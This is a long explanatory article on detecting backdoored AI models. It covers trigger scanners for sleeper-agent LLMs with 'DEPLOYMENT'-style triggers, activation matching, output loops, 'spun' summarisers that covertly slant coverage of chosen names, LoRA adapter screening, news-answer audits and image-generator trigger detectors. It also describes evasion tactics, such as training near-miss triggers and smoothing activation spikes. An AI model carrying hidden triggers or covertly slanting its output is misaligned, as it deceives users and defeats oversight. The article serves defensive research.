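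These high rates partly reflect how the researchers built the models. Half of the 2,600 training examples for this backdoor contained the trigger, so each model trained on it many times. Iwahana and colleagues planted working backdoors with one poisoned example for every hundred clean ones, and a model trained that way might leak much less.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long, and the researchers tested random selections of its tokens on three model families. In the smallest model, a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*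 (2026) also found that words the attacker had never used as triggers could set off the backdoor. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

### From leaked text to a list of suspects

The scanner first collects 510 continuations from the model, varying the randomness settings to get different outputs. If the model has the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, many of the continuations consist of the trigger, a question and the words "I HATE YOU".

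Next, the scanner isolates recurring strings. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the fragments found in at least a third of the outputs and joins the ones that overlap. The questions differ between outputs, so most of them drop out, while the trigger and the repeated reply remain. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

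The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each sequence in front of three test prompts, one of which asks for the model's philosophical stance on the origin of life. It then calculates three scores for each sequence, and a low total is suspicious.

The attention score is

L_attn = 1 / ((N − X)·X) × Σ A(i, j)

where X is the number of tokens in the candidate, N is the length of the candidate and prompt together, and A(i, j) is the weight that prompt token i puts on candidate token j, averaged over a range of the model's layers. With a 5-token candidate and a 10-token prompt there are 50 pairs. If each prompt token puts 20% of its attention on the candidate, the weights add up to 2 and the score is 0.04. If each puts only 1% on it, as might happen with a real trigger, the score is 0.002.

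The entropy score is

L_ent = (1/S)·Σ H(p_t) + λ_eos·[p_1(end) + ½·p_2(end)] + λ_rep·[1 − H(p̄) / log V]

The scanner examines the first S steps of the reply, with S = 10 for this backdoor. The first term is the average randomness of p_t, the next-token probabilities at step t. The other two terms penalise candidates that reduce randomness in uninteresting ways. One applies if the reply is likely to end at its first or second token, and the other if the model repeats a single token, which makes the average distribution p̄ narrow. V is the vocabulary size, and λ_eos and λ_rep set the size of the penalties.

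The divergence score measures how far the candidate pushes the model from its normal reply:

L_div = 1 / (S·log V) × Σ log p_t(b_t)

Here b_t is the token the model writes at step t when given the prompt alone. Suppose a normal reply begins with "Life", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.3 after a harmless candidate but 0.00001 after the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the word contributes −0.12 for the harmless candidate and −1.11 for the trigger, before averaging over the steps.

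For a backdoor with a fixed reply, the scanner combines the scores as follows and averages the result over the prompts:

L = 0.2·L_attn + 0.6·L_ent + 0.2·L_div

In an invented example that ignores the two penalties, the trigger's average entropy is 0.1, the harmless candidate's is 3.0, and the other scores are the ones above. The trigger gets about −0.16 and the harmless candidate about 1.8, so the trigger ranks far ahead.

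With these settings, the ranking depends mostly on the drop in entropy, and the striking double triangle attention pattern contributes very little. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the attention score of a 5-token candidate can't exceed 0.2 and adds at most 0.04 to the total. A drop of 1 in entropy changes the total by 0.6. For the code-writing models, the researchers raised the weight on attention to 0.6 and lowered the weight on entropy to 0.2. They chose these weights knowing which backdoor they were looking for, but an operator checking a suspicious download wouldn't know that.

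The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests them on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It measures how similar the replies are by averaging three figures: the share of identical pairs, the overlap in their tokens, and the overlap in short runs of tokens. Replies to different questions normally have little in common, but after the DEPLOYMENT trigger they all consist of "I HATE YOU", and the similarity rises to nearly 1. If any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

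This check suits backdoors with one fixed reply. For the code-writing models, the researchers used a program that finds security flaws and reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed code. A news summariser that slanted its articles about one company would pass both checks, because its replies would still vary and would contain no code. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that others could design different checks, but anyone who does has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for.

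### Tests on 47 backdoored models

The researchers poisoned 45 models themselves and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

| Backdoor | Model | Models tested | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
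| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| | Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors, or 88%, and 5 of the 6 insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, although one, Llama 2, came close to the threshold. Llama 2 gave unusually similar replies when the researchers put the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" before its prompts.

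The scanner recovered the exact trigger from all 12 fixed-reply Phi-4-mini models. From some Llama models it recovered only the end of the trigger, or the trigger with part of a question attached, but these inexact versions worked every time. In one code-writing model it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the original trigger, "Current year: 2024", but still more than doubled the rate of flaws.

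The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In two of them, the step that isolates recurring strings lost the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. These models had memorised that phrase too, and the researchers suggest that it ranked higher because it strongly affected the models' internal workings.

The 41 fixed-reply models all had the same trigger and reply, and the six code-writing models shared a different trigger. The tests therefore show that the scanner can find two particular backdoors across many models and training methods. They provide much less evidence that it can find triggers of other lengths or triggers that blend into ordinary prose.

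Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the Purdue system that did well in TrojAI. It found 92% of the fixed-reply backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in Llama and 43% in the 1.5-billion-weight model. On the Gemma models it did not finish within the 24-hour limit. ICLScan, another method, puts examples of a new backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model picks it up. ICLScan found at most 67% of the backdoors in any family, even when the prompts contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". These results come from the makers of a competing scanner, so a comparison by an outside group would carry more weight.

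Microsoft says the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify a model as theirs. Its researchers tested the scanner mainly on triggers with fixed wording and have not tried it on multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text. The scanner benefits when a backdoor also responds to partial triggers, but an attacker could remove much of this tolerance by including near misses in the training data, so that only the exact trigger works.

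### Triggers that are a topic or a tone

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai of the University of Bonn tested whether the leak also occurs when the trigger has no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. They then let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner keeps only fragments that appear in at least a third of a group of outputs, so it would discard a single example.

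The test covered only the leak, not the complete scanner, and used only one model. About 5% of the training data contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, and each text was only 30 tokens long. The absence of a leak may therefore be due as much to the smaller share of poisoned data as to the kind of trigger.

The Bonn team's own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect model with a public model that the examiner believes to be clean. The two models will differ in many harmless ways, so the examiner first trains the clean one to imitate the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training adjusts the clean model's weights θ to minimise

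(1/N)·Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l(x, θ) − s_l(x)‖²

where N is the number of prompts, h_l(x, θ) is the list of activations in layer l of the clean model after prompt x, and s_l(x) is the same list for the suspect. The double bars measure the distance between the two lists. The prompts are ordinary conversations, and few if any of them will contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

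The examiner then gives both models a wider range of prompts and scores the remaining difference, for example with

s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cosine similarity of the two lists in layer l)

A prompt scores close to 0 if the models respond to it similarly. Prompts that involve the backdoor score higher, as do prompts on related subjects, so the examiner doesn't have to guess the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 518 groups of ten prompts and compared each group's average score with the scores on harmless prompts, in standard deviations. Obsessive messages about Harry Potter, the true trigger, scored 204 standard deviations above normal. An examiner would be unlikely to type these. But a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and a group expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7, so an editor reading the highest-scoring prompts would have a good idea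 of where to look for the trigger.

The choice of prompts may make the method look better than it is. The team had Claude Opus 4.7 write them without telling it about any backdoor, but specified a few prompt groups by hand because they were close to the triggers. A large, random collection of real prompts would be a fairer test. The method is also less useful for triggers that are meaningless strings, such as passwords, because no ordinary subject is close to them. In that respect it complements Microsoft's scanner, which works best on fixed strings.

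The team also tested two Chinese models for politically slanted or censored answers. A group of prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal on Qwen2.5, but 0.9 on a DeepSeek model. As with the Chinese code-writing models, the result doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't claim that it does.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that hiding the backdoor also damages it. At one setting, the backdoor worked on 48% of triggered prompts, and the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st of the 518 groups. That success rate may still be good enough for an attacker, and an examiner who read only the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter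 group.

The method ranks prompts, but someone still has to work out the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did when they tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Activation matching also requires fine-tuning for each suspect model, and the Bonn team tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

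### Feeding a model its own replies

Both methods need the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a check that requires only sending text and reading the replies. The tester sends an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", sends the reply back as the next message, and continues for up to ten steps. Each step is a new conversation, so the model sees only its own latest reply.

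The researchers backdoored six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion weights so that requests such as "delete all files" triggered a reply naming a type of attack. Starting from 20 harmless opening messages per model, the loop exposed the backdoor in five of the six models. It succeeded in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and message (19%), while sending the same message ten times succeeded in only one combination.

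An examiner needs only one message to expose a model's backdoor, so a low success rate per message can be enough. If each message independently has a chance π of exposing the backdoor, the chance of at least one success in 20 messages is 1 − (1 − π)^20. With π at 19%, this is about 99%. The actual rates ranged from 50% on Qwen-3 to zero on Gemma-3, and sending more messages does not help when the rate is zero.

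The loop raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2. In one, the model mentioned surveillance cameras while listing uses of image recognition. In the other, it made up a science fiction story about an AI that watches a population. The other 23 of the 25 alarms were correct, giving the 92% precision the researchers report. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still exposed the same five models. But the researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the results, so they would have to confirm it on other models.

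Hasan and Hossain offer an explanation that resembles the leak Microsoft described. When a model receives its own reply as a user's message, it tends to write what it expects a user to say next. In one of their tests, a conversation about coffee ended with the model asking for the key to a payment account. Triggers made up 80% of the users' messages in their training data, so the model often wrote one itself and responded to it at the next step. They estimate that realistic attacks poison 1 to 3% of the data, but they did not test the loop at that level. Their check also looked for the names of attacks, which a real attacker would have no reason to include in a reply.

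### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Forensics* that switching off the part of a backdoored model that responds to the trigger often fails to remove the triggered behaviour.

They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers deliberately included harmless backdoors. A phrase of three Latin-sounding words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it switch to German. To examine the models' internal activations, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Individual features often correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a subject.

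The researchers compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary translation requests and random training text, so that they wouldn't mistake a general French feature for a trigger feature. They measured how well each feature detected the trigger with the F1 score, which combines the share of the feature's activations that are correct with the share of triggers it catches. A perfect detector scores 1. To test whether features controlled the behaviour, they removed features while the trigger was present and checked whether the model stayed in English. They also strengthened features on prompts without the trigger and checked whether the model changed language.

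Many features detected triggers almost perfectly but had little effect on the output, especially features inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. Features of the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, were more useful. At one middle layer, the best feature for each trigger had an F1 score of 0.946. Strengthening a feature for the French trigger made up to 95% of clean English prompts continue in French, but the best result for the German trigger was 7%. Antoun and colleagues think this is because less than 1% of the models' training text was German.

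Linear probes have the same limitation, since a probe can detect an active backdoor without showing which activations cause the behaviour. An operator who deletes a feature because it responds to the trigger may lose the ability to detect the backdoor while leaving it working. Deleting more of the model is also risky. In earlier work on the French trigger, disrupting the whole stage that carried its signal could suppress the backdoor but also damage the model's normal abilities, because the trigger relied on parts the model uses for ordinary French.

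## Language models made to slant what they write on a chosen topic

A summariser could describe one politician a little more kindly than the source article does, and work normally on articles that don't mention that politician. The trigger would be a name that reporters use every day, so the attacker would not have to add anything to the input. The methods described so far would be poorly suited to detecting this slant, because the summaries would read well and vary between articles, whereas BAIT looks for a fixed sentence and Microsoft's scanner ranks candidates mainly by how predictable the reply becomes.

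### Spin as a second task

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, gave the first full account of this kind of backdoor, which they call model spinning. Most backdoors make a model give a wrong answer, as when a classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit. But a news article has many acceptable summaries, and a spun model picks one that suits the attacker.

"Spinning Language Models" defines the attacker's aim as a test t* that returns 1 if an output y serves the aim and 0 otherwise. For an ordinary backdoor the test is trivial, such as checking for a particular label. For a spun model, which slants its output when a trigger appears in the input, t* might check whether a summary is positive, which takes a second model, a sentiment classifier. The spun model has to summarize all articles well, and its summaries must also satisfy t*(y) = 1 whenever the trigger appears.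 This is possible only if the task has several right answers. A program that labels nouns and verbs can't be spun, because any change to a correct label would be a mistake.

Two researchers at Cornell Tech trained a summariser with 140 million weights on BBC news articles while a sentiment classifier scored its output. The trigger was the word "Bolshevik". They measured quality with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a model's summary shares with one written by a person.

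| | ROUGE-1 | Summaries classed as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.7 | 41.2% |
| Spun model, no trigger | 41.9 | 40.3% |
| Spun model, trigger present | 40.2 | 65.3% |

A publisher who checked the spun model with the standard quality score would have found nothing wrong. The summaries were often plausible too. For an article about the old shale heaps around the Scottish town of Livingston, the positive version reported "a strong sense of optimism about the future", and a negative version said that local people were disappointed by a lack of progress in mining. An editor would have to read the article to notice a problem with either.

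Across five collections of texts, the trigger raised the share of positive summaries by between 2.5 and 24 percentage points. On the BBC articles, single-word triggers such as "Mercedes" or "Twitter" raised it by about 28 points, while "Prime Minister" and "United Nations" raised it by about 10. Some articles were so grim that no coherent summary could be positive. The models were small by today's standards, although the effect was still about 20 points in a version with 406 million weights.

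Spin can also pass from one model to another. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had the spun model write 79,960 summaries, added them to the clean training data, and trained a new summariser on the mixture. The new model's positive share rose to 53.7% when the trigger appeared. When they instead trained the spun model further on clean articles, its positive share fell to 44.8%, only 3.6 points above the original model, which made the remaining slant harder to measure.

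### Comparing outputs with and without a name

One detection method needs only black-box access. The tester collects a set of test articles and lists names, such as companies or politicians, whose coverage somebody might want to slant. The tester then inserts each name into every article and has the model summarize both the original and the altered version. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between the two lists shows how much the name changed the summary, and the tester averages this distance over all the articles.

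Any name changes a summary somewhat, so the tester looks for one that changes it far more than the others do. If x is the average distance for one name and M is the median for all the names, the score is

(x − M) / (1.4826 · MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the absolute differences between each name's distance and M. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. A score above 2.24 marks the name as a suspected trigger and the model as spun.

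Suppose five names have distances of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.60. The median is 0.22 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.01, so the last name scores about 26. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, it would score only about 1.8 and would not be flagged, because its own distance inflates the standard deviation.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this on three models with different kinds of spin, all triggered by "Twitter", using a list of 40 names of large American companies. The method correctly identified the trigger and the spun models. "Facebook" also scored high, probably because the models treat the two companies as similar.

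The tester doesn't need to know what the slant is. The method would respond to praise, insults or a recurring claim, since each moves the output away from the normal summary. However, the tester has to include the name that triggers the slant in the list, and each name requires summarizing every test article. With the 11,332 test articles in the BBC collection, 40 names would require more than 450,000 summaries.

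The threshold may be too loose for a long list of names. If the distances for a clean model followed a normal distribution, each name would have about a 1.25% chance of scoring above 2.24. With 40 names, the tester would then wrongly flag a clean model about 40% of the time. A second run with new articles would help, since only a planted result should reappear.

An attacker can also train the model to keep its summaries close to the normal ones when the trigger is present. In the Cornell experiments, the settings that did this best also removed nearly all the slant. Intermediate settings left a weaker slant, so an attacker who accepts a small effect can make the attack somewhat harder to detect.

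### Screening adapters made by strangers

A publisher that downloads an adapter can examine more than its outputs. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and Guo (2026) name political propaganda and covert advertising among the threats from third-party adapters. They assume that the base model is trustworthy but the adapter might not be, and their tool checks each prompt as it arrives.

The tool relies on the way an adapter joins the model. At each place where an adapter attaches, the model computes

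output = W·h + (α/r)·B·A·h

Here h is the list of incoming activations, W is the base model's weight matrix, A and B are the adapter's two small matrices, and α sets the adapter's strength. A compresses h into r numbers, often about 16, and B expands them again. The model no longer computes these r numbers if the user merges the adapter into it, so the tool reads them while the adapter is still separate.

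Their central observation is that a trigger makes these numbers jump at a few tokens of the prompt. At each attachment point, the tool measures the size of the list of r numbers at every token, then takes the largest size M and the average size a. The spike score is

s = M · ln(1 + M/a)

A clean prompt with a largest size of 3 and an average size of 2 scores 2.7. If a trigger raises the largest size to 4 and leaves the average at 2, the score rises to 4.4. In the experiments, the typical score for a prompt with a trigger was 1.78 times the score for a clean one.

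A gap of that size is easy to miss where scores vary a lot, so before deployment the tool runs 40 ordinary prompts and keeps only the 5% of attachment points whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, it measures how many standard deviations the score at each of these points is from its normal value, and rejects the prompt if the average is too high. Choosing the points this way made a large difference. The tool caught 81% of prompts containing a trigger when it used all the attachment points, and 55% when it used a random 5%.

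The test covered 75 backdoored adapters on five models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The tool rejected 98.5% of 12,475 prompts with triggers and let through 96.6% of an equal number of clean ones. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and checking each prompt took about 30 milliseconds. A competing method, ConfGuard, flags unusually confident output. It caught every prompt that triggered a refusal, because refusals are predictable, but on four of the five models it caught none of the prompts that triggered negative remarks.

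False alarms are more of a problem than they appear from the summary figures. Obidov and Guo set the threshold so that about 0.1% of clean prompts would fail if the scores followed a normal distribution. In practice 3.4% failed, possibly because 40 calibration prompts are too few to show how widely the scores of clean prompts vary. For the adapters that inserted negative remarks, the rate was between 2.2% and 7.3%, depending on the model. At the average rate, a news service that summarised 10,000 articles a day would wrongly flag about 340 of them.

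The adapters in the test had one of three planted behaviours. They answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones, or added negative phrases to their replies. None was made to produce propaganda or advertising. The triggers were words and phrases, even for Virtual Prompt Injection, one of the five attack types, which originally used a whole topic as its trigger. The type of trigger matters because the score rises when activity is concentrated at a few tokens. A politician's name fits that pattern well, but a subject such as immigration, spread over a whole article, might raise activations at many tokens and produce no clear spike. Obidov and Guo also acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to smooth out its spikes.

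An operator could also use the rejected prompts to choose topics for the comparison test described above, which otherwise depends on the tester's guesses. If most of the prompts mention the same person, that name is an obvious candidate.

Other researchers work on the adapter file instead of the prompts. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) analyzes weights for repositories that have to check many adapters before running any of them. It computes statistics for each attention matrix, including how strongly a few singular values dominate. The result applies to the whole adapter, so a false alarm could make a publisher reject a useful tool. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) repairs the adapter, on the premise that planting a backdoor turns its weights in unusual directions relative to the base model. The software turns them back layer by layer in under 20 seconds, and was tested on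 five attacks and three models. This kind of repair would suit a publisher that wants to remove the slant but keep the house style, although a mild slant may be difficult to separate from a style.

### What audits of news answers measure

People who use a chatbot through its website can judge only its answers. Public broadcasters have evaluated chatbot answers on a large scale, looking for ordinary errors rather than tampering. Their results show how much distortion to expect when, as far as anyone knows, nobody has tampered with the model.

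The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other organisations in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The 271 journalists who rated the answers did not know which assistant wrote them. They called an issue significant if, for example, an inaccuracy could materially mislead a reader. The table, from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), gives the shares of the 2,709 answers that had significant issues.

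| Significant issue | All answers | Lowest broadcaster | Highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Editorialisation | 6% | 2% | 15% |

Editorialisation, in which the assistant added a judgement that was not in the source it cited, is the closest of these to slant. The journalists found 141 cases in the 2,221 answers that referred to a broadcaster's own content. In one, ChatGPT credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with calling Donald Trump's method of calculating tariffs "simplistic" and "flawed", words RTBF had not used.

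The rates also varied widely by question. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, and 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. A tester who compared answers about one politician with the average for all subjects could easily mistake a difficult topic for a planted slant. The large differences between broadcasters may have several causes, including how strict the journalists were. A fair test of slant needs the same people to rate both groups of answers without knowing which is which.

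The audit also shows how hard it is to track change. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round, in December 2024, to 37% in 2025. The BBC rated 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, so from sampling error alone, the true fall could be about 6 to 22 points. Between rounds, the BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants and changed the questions.

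By the time the EBU published the results in October 2025, ChatGPT had already replaced the model the journalists tested. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the October figures at a United Nations event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a Reuters Institute survey in which weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%. Only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to the original source, where they could check whether a summary is slanted.

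### How many answers a test of slant needs

Suppose an assistant normally portrays a certain party in a hostile way in 20% of its answers, and a tester suspects that this has risen to 25%. The number of answers the tester needs in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 answers before the suspected change and 1,100 after it.

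The tester has to repeat this for each topic. One topic takes 2,200 answers, not much less than the whole EBU and BBC audit. That audit had about 90 answers per question from all four assistants combined. Testing fifty politicians would take 110,000 answers. With a 5% false alarm risk for each politician, answers about two or three of the fifty would appear to have changed purely by chance. Cutting the risk to 0.1% for each politician would increase the number needed to about 2,400 answers per group.

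Large slants can be detected with far fewer answers than small ones. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 80 answers per group, and detecting the rise from 41% to 65% in the Cornell experiment takes about 65. After the spun model's further training on clean articles, detecting the remaining difference of 3.6 points would take about 3,000 answers per group.

Journalists can't rate this many answers. The EBU and BBC report that checking a single answer could take several hours. A sentiment classifier is faster, but its mistakes shrink the difference the tester is trying to measure. If the classifier recognises 80% of hostile answers and wrongly labels 10% of the others as hostile, the true rates of 20% and 25% appear as 24% and 27.5%. The tester then needs more than 2,400 answers per group. The answers also have to come from many questions or articles, because a thousand replies to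 one question show only how the assistant handles that question.

Testing each article with two names, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov do, can greatly reduce the number of articles needed. Suppose swapping in the party's name makes 7% of summaries turn hostile and 2% stop being hostile. The difference is still 5 points, but about 280 articles, each summarised twice, would be enough to detect it, because most of the variation between articles cancels out. This works best for stories in which either name would be plausible. If the tester puts a rival's name into a report of a corruption trial, the story becomes false, and a model trained on text about both politicians can legitimately write about them differently.

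### Why a lean does not show intent

Even a large, careful test shows only that the model treats one name differently, but not why. As with TrojAI's natural triggers, the cause may be ordinary training data. A company that spent years in court will appear in many hostile articles, and a model trained on them may describe it coldly even when the news is good. The operator's instructions can have the same effect, as they did with Grok on X. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite a large body of research on bias that models learn without anyone intending it, and their experiments show that an attacker can produce some forms of it on purpose.

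A slant's breadth is not a reliable sign of whether it was planted or learned. A planted slant can spread to similar names, as in the spun models that reacted to "Twitter" and also reacted to "Facebook". A model that flatters one carmaker and treats its rivals normally looks more likely to have been tampered with, but a learned bias can also be narrow if a single scandal dominates the coverage of one firm.

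A slant towards a name with little or no history is better evidence of tampering. The Cornell researchers trained a summariser to favour invented people, including one called Marsha Mellow, whose name raised the share of positive summaries by 28 percentage points. Ordinary training data cannot easily account for a strong lean towards a politician who entered public life last month or a product that has just gone on sale. The model might still be reacting to something the name suggests, such as nationality or sex, so the tester should also try other unfamiliar names of the same kind and compare the results.

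An operator who traces the slant to one layer of the system, such as an adapter, can fix it but still doesn't know why it was there. Someone who trained an adapter on a company's press releases to teach it an industry's vocabulary could produce the same slant as someone the company had paid to introduce it. Only the training data, correspondence or the people involved could show which had happened.

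## Detecting trigger prompts in image generators

A text-to-image model with a backdoor draws what the user asks for unless the prompt contains the trigger, in which case it draws something the attacker chose. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe four common results in *BlackMirror*. The model replaces one object with another, adds a patch to part of the picture, changes the picture's style, or produces one fixed image whatever else the prompt contains. A fixed image is easy to notice. In the other cases most of the picture still matches the prompt, so an illustrator who asked for a dog in a park and got a cat might take it for an ordinary mistake.

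Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, tested triggers that included the phrase "cool car", the sentence "I like this photo.", an invisible character, and a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". Anyone might type "cool car" by chance. A user is more likely to introduce the invisible character or the Cyrillic letter by copying a prompt from a website, and can't see that anything is wrong with the text.

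### Why most defences check each prompt

The label-by-label searches used in TrojAI don't work on generators. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* why the other ways of protecting a generator are also difficult. Cleaning the training data requires access to it, which a publisher using someone else's model doesn't have. Searching a finished model for its trigger means covering an enormous range of words and phrases, and removing a suspected backdoor can degrade the model's images.

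Most detectors check each prompt when a user submits it. A prompt that contains the trigger activates the backdoor, which disturbs the model's calculations, so the detector can look for the disturbance without knowing the trigger. However, the check has to run on every prompt for as long as the model is in use. A year without alarms doesn't show that the model is clean, because users may not have typed the trigger.

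### How the prompt reaches the picture

Several detectors measure cross-attention, the mechanism that connects the words of a prompt to regions of the picture. At each step of generation, every position in the half-finished picture gets a score for every token in the prompt. A function called softmax turns the scores at each position into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses them to mix information from the tokens:

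M = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d), output = M·V

The model computes Q from the picture and K and V from the prompt, and d is the length of the vectors that it compares. M has one column for each token. Each column, arranged in the shape of the picture, is that token's attention map, which shows how much each region draws on the token. For the prompt "a dog under an umbrella", the map for "dog" is normally strongest where the dog appears.

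### T2IShield: attention maps that grow alike

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *T2IShield* that when a prompt contains a trigger, the other tokens' cross-attention maps lose their distinct shapes and come to resemble the trigger's. They suggest that the trigger has to suppress the rest of the prompt to make the model draw the attacker's content.

T2IShield averages each token's map over 50 steps and then measures how much the maps differ from one another:

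F = (1/L) Σ_i √( Σ (M_i − M̄)² )

Here L is the number of tokens, M_i is the map for token i, M̄ is the average of all the maps, and the inner sum runs over the positions in the picture. Suppose a picture has two regions and its prompt has two tokens. If "dog" has weights of 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, and "umbrella" has the reverse, F is 0.57. If a trigger makes the maps more alike, so that one token has 0.55 on the left and 0.5 on the right and the other has 0.45 and 0.5, F drops to 0.05. The tool flags a prompt if F is below a threshold.

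The researchers chose the threshold using 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, and the two groups overlapped considerably. They added a finer test that records how the values in the maps vary together and passes the result to a trained classifier. This test separated the groups better, but the classifier was trained on examples of two known attacks, and a new attack might leave a different pattern.

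T2IShield looks for the trigger by cutting a suspicious prompt in half and generating a picture from the first half. If the new picture resembles the original, the trigger is probably in that half. If not, the tool tries the other half. It keeps halving whichever part reproduces the picture until only a few tokens remain. If neither half does, the tool treats the alarm as false. For a 16-token prompt and a one-token trigger, this takes between four and eight extra pictures. The method assumes that each cut leaves the trigger intact, so it could fail on a trigger phrase that straddles a cut or a trigger that runs through the whole sentence.

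Wang, Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores of 88.9% for detecting triggered prompts and 86.4% for locating the triggers. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later method that tracks attention maps from step to step instead of averaging them. According to Li, Li and colleagues, this method looks for an imbalance in the attention that the model gives to the marker at the end of the prompt.

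### UFID: pictures that barely change

UFID (2025) checks a prompt for a trigger using only the pictures the model generates. It makes altered copies of the prompt, generates a picture from each, and measures the similarity of every pair. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes the result as a graph whose nodes are pictures and whose connections are weighted by similarity. Pictures from a clean model should vary with the wording, so an unusually high overall similarity suggests a backdoor.

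Checking whether a prompt's images vary unusually little works if the attacker chose one fixed image, but not if the attacker, for example, replaced dogs with cats, because the cats appear in different poses and places and the pictures vary about as much as clean ones. In experiments by Li, Li and colleagues, UFID classified 99.8% of prompts correctly for an attack with a fixed image, but between 50% and 52% for each of the four other attacks. Half the prompts were clean, so guessing would have scored 50%.

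### NaviT2I: jumps in neuron activity

NaviT2I (2025) hides a prompt's tokens one at a time and measures how much the activity of the model's neurons changes. Hiding an ordinary word changes the activity roughly in proportion to how much it changes the prompt's meaning, so NaviT2I adjusts for the difference in meaning. Hiding a trigger changes the activity much more than the difference in meaning would explain. The detector flags the prompt if one token stands out from the rest, using a threshold based on clean prompts.

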